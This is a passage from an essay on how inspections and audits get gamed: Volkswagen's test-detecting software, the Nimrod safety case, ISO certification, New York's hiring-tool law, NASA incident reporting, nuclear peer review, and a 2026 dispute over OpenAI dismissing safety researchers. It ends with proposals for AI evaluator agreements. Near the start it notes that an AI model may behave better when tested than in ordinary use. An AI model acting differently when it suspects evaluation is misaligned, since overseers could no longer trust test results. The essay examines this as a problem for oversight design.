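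Running the controls fully all the time would have caused other problems. According to the prosecutors' account reproduced by DieselNet, a technical information service, some cars developed hardware faults around 2012. Engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time on the road in the cleaner laboratory mode, which put more stress on the exhaust system. They explained the software to senior managers, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. In 2014 the engineers refined it so that a car started in "street mode" and switched to laboratory mode only when it detected a test.

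That year, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and measured their exhaust gases on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it, which showed that neither the instruments nor road driving alone could account for the Volkswagens' figures.

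A faulty part could also have caused the high readings on the road, so they did not prove fraud. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but Californian officials tested the updated cars and still found too much pollution. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that the company admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat emissions tests, after regulators had demanded an explanation. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports that about 590,000 of the cars were sold in the United States. Volkswagen paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

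The university researchers had no right of entry and never saw the software. They succeeded because they measured the same gases in a way the software's designers had not planned for. Repeating the laboratory test would only have produced more passes. Since 2017 the European Union has required new types of car to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as a laboratory test. The road test is harder to cheat, though engineers could in principle design for it too if its route and conditions became predictable.

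A second measurement can also reveal interference with the instruments. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* studies Chinese cities that signed contracts with the companies running their air monitoring stations. The stations' pollution readings fell around the time of the contracts, while satellite readings stayed flat.

An AI model may also behave better under test, even if none of its developers meant it to. More tests of the same kind may just produce more examples of good behaviour. Records of the model's ordinary use provide a second measurement. They are harder to interpret because nobody controlled the conditions, but the model was probably less likely to respond as if it were being tested.

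### Safety on paper

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air duct. The aircraft's safety case, finished only about a year and a half earlier, should have identified this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister whom the British government asked to investigate, published his review in October 2009. He called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, had written most of it for the Ministry of Defence. Haddon-Cave found that people at every stage assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the work as documenting that safety, so they had little reason to look hard for evidence against it.

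The Nimrod safety case rated the relevant fire hazard as improbable. BAE Systems had not finished assessing the hazards, leaving about 40% "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave concluded that the company's representatives deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished at the meeting where they presented the work as complete. The independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, supported approval although its staff had not read BAE Systems' reports.

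The independent reviewer of the Nimrod's safety case had the right to see everything but did not use it. The aircraft themselves provided better evidence. Nimrods had a long record of fuel leaks, and in November 2004 a hot-air duct had burst on another one. A reviewer who checked the maintenance records would have had good reason to question the claim that a fire was improbable. Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be shorter and that the people who operate the equipment write more of them. He suggested calling them "risk cases", because a team asked to show that something is safe tends to look for evidence that it is.

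A certificate can mislead as much as a safety case can. In August 2012 RINA, an Italian certification company, certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that covers fire safety. A local firm had done the audit for RINA. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire killed more than 250 workers. Locked exits and barred windows trapped many of them.

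In 2020 a Pakistani court found that two men had started the fire deliberately, after a demand for money from the owners. No auditor could have been expected to foresee arson, but the exits mattered whatever started the fire, and checking them takes no special expertise. The doors may have been open on the day of the audit, or the auditors may not have tried them, and a certificate would not show which.

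To test whether people can escape a building, an inspector can ring the alarm at an unexpected hour and time how long everyone takes to leave. The result is outcome data, meaning evidence of what happens rather than of the procedures meant to make it happen. For the Nimrod, outcome data would have been the number of leaks and burst ducts. People can falsify outcome data too, as private auditors did with pollution readings in Gujarat. But a false number is easier to expose than a procedure that exists only on paper, because someone else can repeat the measurement.

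### What certificates are worth on average

Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a formal policy but doesn't change its daily practice. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often do this to look legitimate without disrupting their work. Nimrod and Ali Enterprises are extreme examples that drew close scrutiny only because people died. To find out how common decoupling is, researchers have to study ordinary certified firms as well.

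The most studied certificate of this kind is ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a firm's effect on the environment. A certified firm needs a policy, targets, procedures and regular internal audits, and an outside auditor checks that it has them. The standard sets no limit on pollution, so a heavily polluting plant can be certified.

Even so, some studies find that certified plants do better. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash reported in 2005 that certified American facilities reduced their toxic emissions more than uncertified ones did, and in a separate study that they complied better with air pollution law. Potoski and Prakash tried to account for the possibility that cleaner firms are more likely to seek a certificate, but this is difficult to do completely. Philippe Barla's 2007 study of 37 pulp and paper mills in Quebec found less improvement. Certification did not reduce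 the solid particles in the mills' wastewater, and its effects varied considerably from mill to mill.

For a study published in 2007, Olivier Boiral interviewed people at nine certified Canadian organisations and found that staff often put their documents in order just before an audit and paid little attention to the system afterwards. Michael Power's theory of auditing would predict such ceremonial compliance. But a review of 94 studies that Boiral and three colleagues published in 2018 found that most reported benefits. Many relied on managers' own descriptions of their performance, so the review probably makes certification look better than it is.

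The results are easier to reconcile if firms with the same certificate differ widely in how thoroughly they apply the standard. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found in 2011 that facilities that implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly had improved more than those that did so superficially. Suppose that, of 100 certified plants of the same size, 60 take the standard seriously and cut their pollution by 10%, while the other 40 change nothing. Total pollution falls by 6%, so a researcher will correctly report that certification is associated with improvement. But a customer who picks one of the plants at random has a 40% chance of choosing one that did nothing.

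Certificates of this kind are therefore weak evidence in a firm's favour, and the Ali Enterprises case does not justify dismissing them all. They would be stronger evidence if the certifier also published each plant's emissions before and after certification. Plants that had adopted the standard only superficially would then be easier to identify, and would have more reason to implement it properly.

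### The duties nobody measures

The firms discussed so far have not complied with the rule. A firm can also become less safe while improving at everything the inspector checks, if it takes the time for those improvements from safety work that the inspector does not check.

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If working more on one task makes it harder to work on the others, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. When the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer may do better with a weak reward or a fixed wage. One example is a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores and gets less teaching of anything not on the test.

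A hypothetical safety team at an AI company has 40 hours a week to divide between routine tests and an open-ended search for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Each extra ten hours on a task removes less risk than the ten before. Successive blocks of ten hours remove 4, 3, 2 and 1 points of risk when spent on routine tests, and 6, 4, 2 and 1 when spent on the search.

| Hours on routine tests | Hours on open-ended search | Risk removed by tests | Risk removed by search | Total |
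|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| 30 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| 40 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A team that cares about safety and has no inspector will divide its 40 hours equally between routine tests and other safety work. If an inspector arrives who counts only routine tests, and managers' bonuses depend on the count, the team may move all 40 hours to testing. The inspector will see the benefit from tests rise from 7 points to 10 and report an improvement, but the total benefit will have fallen from 17 points to 10 because the team has stopped its other safety work.

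The loss depends on the team's hours being fixed. If the company responds to the inspection by paying for another 20 hours, the team can spend 40 on tests and keep 20 for the search, which removes 20 points. Inspection that brings in new resources can therefore help even with duties it does not measure. It could also help if the tests turn up odd results that make the search easier.

Measured targets do not always crowd out other work. In the 2000s, English hospitals came under strong pressure to see and treat emergency patients within four hours. Steven Kelman and John Friedman reported in 2009 that waiting times had improved greatly. They looked for signs that hospitals had met the target by neglecting other patients or discharging people too early, and found none. At BP's Texas City refinery, however, a low rate of personal injuries drew attention away from the condition of the equipment.

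One remedy is to widen what the inspector looks at, even if some of the new measures are crude. The inspector of the AI company could ask what the team had looked for in the past month that was not on any list, and read its notes on two or three of the leads. This would not produce a score, but it would show managers that open-ended search counts. Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. Someone whose whole job is open-ended search cannot be tempted to spend the week on routine tests. The company still has to decide how many such people to employ, and a manager under pressure over test results may not employ any.

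### Employers who decided the rule was not for them

Firms have the least to do when they can treat a rule as not applying to them. New York City's Local Law 144 shows how hard it can be to detect firms doing this. Since July 2023, the law has required employers to have an independent auditor check certain automated hiring and promotion tools for bias every year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. Cen and Alur give the maximum penalty as $1,500 per instance.

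The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this roughly means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than anything else or lets it overrule other evidence. An employer whose recruiters look at a computer-generated score along with a CV and an interview can conclude that the law does not apply, and it does not have to tell anyone that it has done so.

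For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, but could not determine how many of the other employers had broken New York City's law on automated hiring tools. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might use one in a way the law does not cover, or might be in breach. The researchers called this null compliance, because an outsider cannot tell from a missing report whether an employer has complied.

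In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's law on automated hiring tools. The department mostly waited for complaints and had received two in two years. It had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They called these cases "potential" because they too were unsure which tools the law covers. Applicants rarely know that a computer rejected them, so a system that relies on their complaints will miss most breaches.

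Employers that do have an audit can pass it easily. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) draws on the pair's work at Eticas.ai, a company that sells these audits. The law requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most. If it picks 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. That is below 0.8, a common threshold for suspecting discrimination, but the employer does not have to do anything about it.

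The law also does not specify which data the auditor must use. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that some published audits used data from outside New York, because of the mix of people in them. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which can exclude Native Americans altogether, and they generally have to trust the data the employer provides. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators fully re-examine a small random share of the audited systems. Their company might gain work from stricter rules, but similar checks by the colleges in Gujarat had good results.

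Re-examination would not reach employers that never commissioned an audit. To reach them, the city could require every employer above a certain size to declare each year whether it uses software to screen applicants and, if it considers the software exempt, to explain why. Most could do this in a few lines. An employer that failed to file would then be in breach, and one that gave a false reason would have done so in writing. The city could check a random sample of the claimed exemptions and publish the reasons it rejected, which would also help honest employers that are unsure whether the law covers them.

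AI developers also decide when their own safety frameworks apply. A company may decide that a new version of a model is too similar to the last one to need fresh tests, or that a system used only by its staff does not count as a release. Either decision may be reasonable. If the company has to record the decision and its reasons at the time, a reviewer can challenge it. Otherwise the reviewer will see complete records for every model the company chose to test and may never learn about the others.

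## How inspection affects openness and reporting inside the organisation

When a reviewer sees complete records only for the models a company chose to test, employees may still tell the reviewer about the others. Staff often know about skipped tests or rushed approvals that do not appear in any record. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may tell reviewers about compliance problems they have kept from senior management. They also list self-censorship as a risk of reviews, since employees who fear the consequences will say less.

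Suppose a plant manager discovers that a shift skipped a valve test. Inspectors have a 20% chance of finding out on their own, and the fine if they do is $1 million. Staying silent costs the plant $200,000 on average, so a manager who cares only about money will report the violation only if the fine for reported violations is lower than that. If better inspection raises the chance to 50%, the manager will report it as long as the fine for reported violations is below $500,000.

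The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can offer a discount for reporting without weakening deterrence. If the regulator charges just under $200,000 for a reported violation, skipping the test costs the plant almost as much on average as before, and the regulator learns about the violation. But the company pays the fine, and a discount does not protect the technician who skipped the test from losing their job.

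### Reports that go to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what air traffic control had cleared them to do. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

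The FAA responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting such incidents. Pilots were wary of it because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 the agency handed the reports to NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish pilots. The FAA still funds NASA's programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA. Its analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, may telephone the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, and return the date-stamped part of the form that carries the reporter's name. The anonymous version may go into a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, the analysts alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

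Federal regulations bar the FAA from using a pilot's report of a violation in enforcement. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record it but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that the pilot sent the report within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has no other violation on record from the previous five years. The stamped slip proves that the pilot reported in time.

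The protections for people who report exclude accidents and criminal offences, and NASA passes reports of these to the authorities with the names still on them. Pilots also get no waiver for deliberate violations or for conduct that shows they are not competent to fly. Because these exclusions are published, pilots can work out what protection they will get from a report before they write it.

Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned altitude, and there is a 10% chance that the FAA will notice and impose a 60-day suspension. Reporting the error to NASA takes perhaps half an hour and waives the suspension, which removes an expected loss of six days' flying. The waiver gives pilots a reason to report only because the FAA might find out anyway. Without enforcement, NASA would have to rely entirely on pilots' goodwill.

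In recent years NASA has received roughly 100,000 aviation safety reports a year, and it says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. It warns against using the reports to estimate how often something happens, because people choose whether to report, and those who expect to be caught have more reason to do so. A rise in reports may even be a good sign. In a 1996 study of hospital nursing units, Amy Edmondson found more detected medication errors in units with better leadership, apparently because nurses there were more willing to admit mistakes.

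Nobody has run an experiment to measure how many accidents the system prevents. The FAA waives some penalties in return for the reports, but often in cases it would never have heard about otherwise.

### Peers who keep the ratings secret

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the industry, so each had a stake in how the others ran their reactors.

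About every two years, a team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) spends around two weeks at a nuclear plant. The team includes engineers and operators on loan from other utilities. They watch people work, interview them and compare what they find with best practice elsewhere. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It gives the rating to the company and does not publish it.

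Rees describes closed annual meetings at which chief executives learned how their own plants compared with everyone else's. An executive whose plant had a bad rating had to face peers whose own companies would be endangered by an accident there. A bad rating can also cost money, because the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, has considered the ratings when setting premiums. The insurer also requires INPO membership.

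Secrecy makes it easier for plant staff to be frank, because nothing they tell the visiting team will appear in a newspaper. The visitors, such as a shift supervisor from another utility, also know what the work is like and can't fine anyone. But the ratings affect insurance premiums and executives' reputations, so managers still have some reason to show visitors the plant at its best.

For years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in private, with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year, INPO's president sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended partly on the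 NRC's backing.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO tracked this figure and pressed its members to lower it. But the NRC also tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island, and every shutdown costs a utility money, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from peer review.

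In return, the public loses access to safety information. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO safety reports from a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make them public. People who live near a plant therefore cannot look up its rating or judge whether INPO was too lenient. INPO's teams also visited Davis-Besse while acid was eating through its reactor head, and they did not find the damage either.

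AI companies worry about leaks, so they might welcome peer review on these terms. But they compete directly, whereas most nuclear utilities in the 1980s sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by showing one another how they worked. An engineer who spent two weeks inside a rival AI company would learn things of great value to their own employer.

### Persuasion first, then penalties

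A government inspector with the power to punish can try persuasion first. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, picture enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the inspector explains the problem and asks the firm to fix it. If the firm does not, the regulator sends a warning letter, then fines the firm, then prosecutes it, and finally suspends or revokes its licence. When the firm starts cooperating, the regulator moves back down the pyramid.

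Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator who begins with prosecution will turn willing managers into opponents who disclose only what the law compels, while one who only ever persuades will be exploited by unwilling managers. If everybody knows that the regulator can and will escalate from persuasion to punishment, most cases should be settled by persuasion, and a manager can admit a fault without calling a lawyer first.

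Some of the evidence for this approach comes from Australian nursing homes. Toni Makkai and Braithwaite reported in 1994 that compliance improved after visits from inspectors who made their disapproval clear but treated managers with respect, and worsened after visits from inspectors who treated managers as bad people. Inspectors were not assigned at random, so the harsher ones may have visited more difficult homes. The Australian results are consistent with the finding that American facilities more often kept their promises to police themselves when they had made them without an explicit threat.

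Other studies suggest that the gentle steps achieve little by themselves. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward's 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills found that one additional fine cut the rate of water pollution violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the effect was on mills that had not been fined. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. Tompa and colleagues' review found a similar pattern for workplace injuries. These results are consistent with Ayres and Braithwaite's view that persuasion needs penalties behind it, but they count against a regulator that rarely goes beyond persuasion.

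Inspectors may also find the method hard to apply. In a 2009 study of the Dutch food safety authority, Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk reported that inspectors disagreed about how strict to be in the same situation. They also reported that businesses often saw inspectors' attempts at persuasion as coercion.

The pyramid works only if the regulator comes back. America's workplace safety inspectors visit so few workplaces each year that a firm that ignores friendly advice may not face the next step for decades. The pyramid also depends on the first violation not being a disaster. A regulator dealing with oil platforms or dangerous AI models has reason to start higher up the pyramid, at least for violations that could kill many people.

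Friendly relations also make it easier for an industry to win over its regulator. To counter this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the right to bring a case if the regulator would not. This would restore much of the accountability that INPO gave up, but managers may be less frank if campaigners are present.

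### Does control make people less willing?

Some economists make the stronger claim that control itself makes people less willing to do more than they have to. The best-known evidence is a laboratory experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired students anonymously and gave one student in each pair, the agent, 120 points worth real money. The other, the principal, started with none and received two points for every point the agent gave up.

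Before the agent chose how many points to give, the principal could either set a minimum of 10 or leave the agent free to give nothing. A selfish agent would give 10 with the minimum and nothing without it, so setting the minimum should have benefited the principal. Instead, agents gave an average of 17.5 points when the principal set it and 23 when the principal did not. The principal received twice what the agent gave, so principals who trusted the agent received 46 points on average and those who didn't received 35. When the minimum was five points, agents gave an average of 12.2 with it and 25.1 without it. A minimum of 20 was high enough that setting it no longer caused a significant loss.

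Falk and Kosfeld explain this as a response to distrust. In another version of the experiment, the experimenters imposed the minimum, so agents could not infer from it what the principal thought of them. Agents then gave more than when the principal had chosen the same minimum.

Later experiments found smaller effects. In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner published the results of four repetitions of the versions with the two lower minimums, with 476 participants. Some agents gave less when the principal controlled them, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit of the minimum. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic reported in 2011 that this reaction was weaker when control seemed legitimate, for example because it did not single out one agent.

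Safety inspection differs greatly from this game. The agents played once with a stranger, gave away money and had nothing to hide. The principal set a minimum for what they gave but did not look at anyone's work. An engineer at a chemical plant will work with the same people for years and may be hurt if the relief valve fails. The results still suggest that inspecting every plant, under a rule the local manager did not choose, will cause less resentment than singling out a team its managers suspect. They provide little evidence about whether a technician will tell the inspector about a missed test.

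Since 1995 the EPA has reduced or waived penalties for firms that find a violation themselves, disclose it promptly and fix it. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, and also if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed.

A firm could disclose small violations to win goodwill while hiding large ones. In 2004, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations firms disclosed to the EPA with the agency's own cases and found that firms mostly disclosed minor violations, such as missing paperwork. But Toffel and Short's 2011 study of the same programme found a drop in toxic releases, which suggests that the reports were more than public relations, at least at facilities with clean records.

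Control therefore does not generally stop firms from reporting. But managers and lawyers decided to disclose to the EPA on the firm's behalf, with a known reward. An employee who speaks to an inspector without the firm's approval usually has no such reward, and the firm may punish them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on its response to the attack.

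Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes the events that led to the dismissals. On 1 September a news site published claims about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the attack. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three researchers.

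Korbak and Balesni both linked their dismissal from OpenAI to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

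OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

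OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking "clear policies on handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said they had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told reporters that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI added that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations.

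Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks the design of its models. But colleagues can become more cautious even without knowing who is right, because they saw the man whose job was to talk to the auditors lose it, and nobody has told them which of his conversations, if any, was improper.

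Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and it is difficult to establish how many employees share this fear. The three fired researchers wrote a letter to OpenAI's leaders, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, asking the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

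Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dispute on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to explain by 13 November what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to dismiss them.

The lawmakers' letter also cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, employees saw an important weakness long before outside investigators arrived, and an evaluator they could have approached in confidence might have learned of it in time to ask for the monitoring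 records.

OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November, with the approved lists of interviewees that critics objected to. Anthropic, by contrast, told employees they should share information with METR, except for certain categories such as the architecture of its models, according to Hindustan Times. Reuters reports that METR also may not see customer data or legally privileged information. How Anthropic treats employees who misjudge these exceptions still matters.

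### What an evaluator's agreement would need

An agreement between an AI company and an evaluator could borrow from each of these older arrangements, starting with private interviews. According to Reuters, METR proposed in October that developers allow them. METR had already drawn on answers from key Anthropic employees when it reviewed the company's pilot risk report. But private interviews give employees little protection if managers choose who is interviewed.

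The evaluator should choose whom to interview, including some people at random. Managers can easily guess the source of a finding about a switched-off monitor if the evaluator speaks only to the engineer who knows about it, but they can't tell from the interview list alone if it speaks to 40 people. They may still guess if only three people knew about the monitor, so the evaluator should use the engineer's remark to decide which logs to request, then cite the logs in its report. Sources are harder to protect at an AI company than among pilots who report to NASA, because thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, while far fewer people could have described a particular training run.

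Employees also need protection from retaliation, with its limits written down in advance. The agreement could list what employees may discuss, with whom and through which channels. It should protect employees who make an honest mistake about those limits, much as NASA's system protects inadvertent violations, but not someone who sends model designs to a journalist or a competitor. California's SB 53 already protects certain employees when they report serious dangers to the authorities or their superiors, but not when they report them to a private evaluator.

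An employee whose contact with the evaluator is secret can't easily prove that the company retaliated for it. The evaluator could solve this by giving the employee a dated receipt, similar to NASA's stamped slip, which the employee keeps and need never show to anyone. If the company later dismisses the employee, he or she could use the receipt to require written reasons from the company, given to an arbitrator whom both sides accept. The receipt should not prevent the dismissal, because people who expect to lose their jobs for other reasons would then have a motive to collect receipts.

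Finally, employees need a way to approach the evaluator without waiting for an interview. Apollo has to involve OpenAI first, so approaching it doesn't help someone who is worried about a manager. The evaluator could instead run its own contact point, which employees would reach without using company devices, and tell them which subjects it can't discuss. If somebody reports an immediate danger, the evaluator should warn the company at once without naming the person who reported it.

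OpenAI insists on independent confirmation before Apollo publishes what an employee said, which is compatible with this. But an evaluator that cannot confirm a serious warning should at least be able to take it to the company's board without asking the managers concerned for permission.

A company that agrees to these terms will probably look worse for a while, because its evaluator will hear about more problems than evaluators elsewhere. To make this easier to accept, the evaluator could give the company a fixed time to repair most faults before publishing them, and publish early only if the company does nothing. It could also publish how many employees approached it each year. At a company with thousands of staff, a count of zero would be a reason to ask whether employees felt free to speak.
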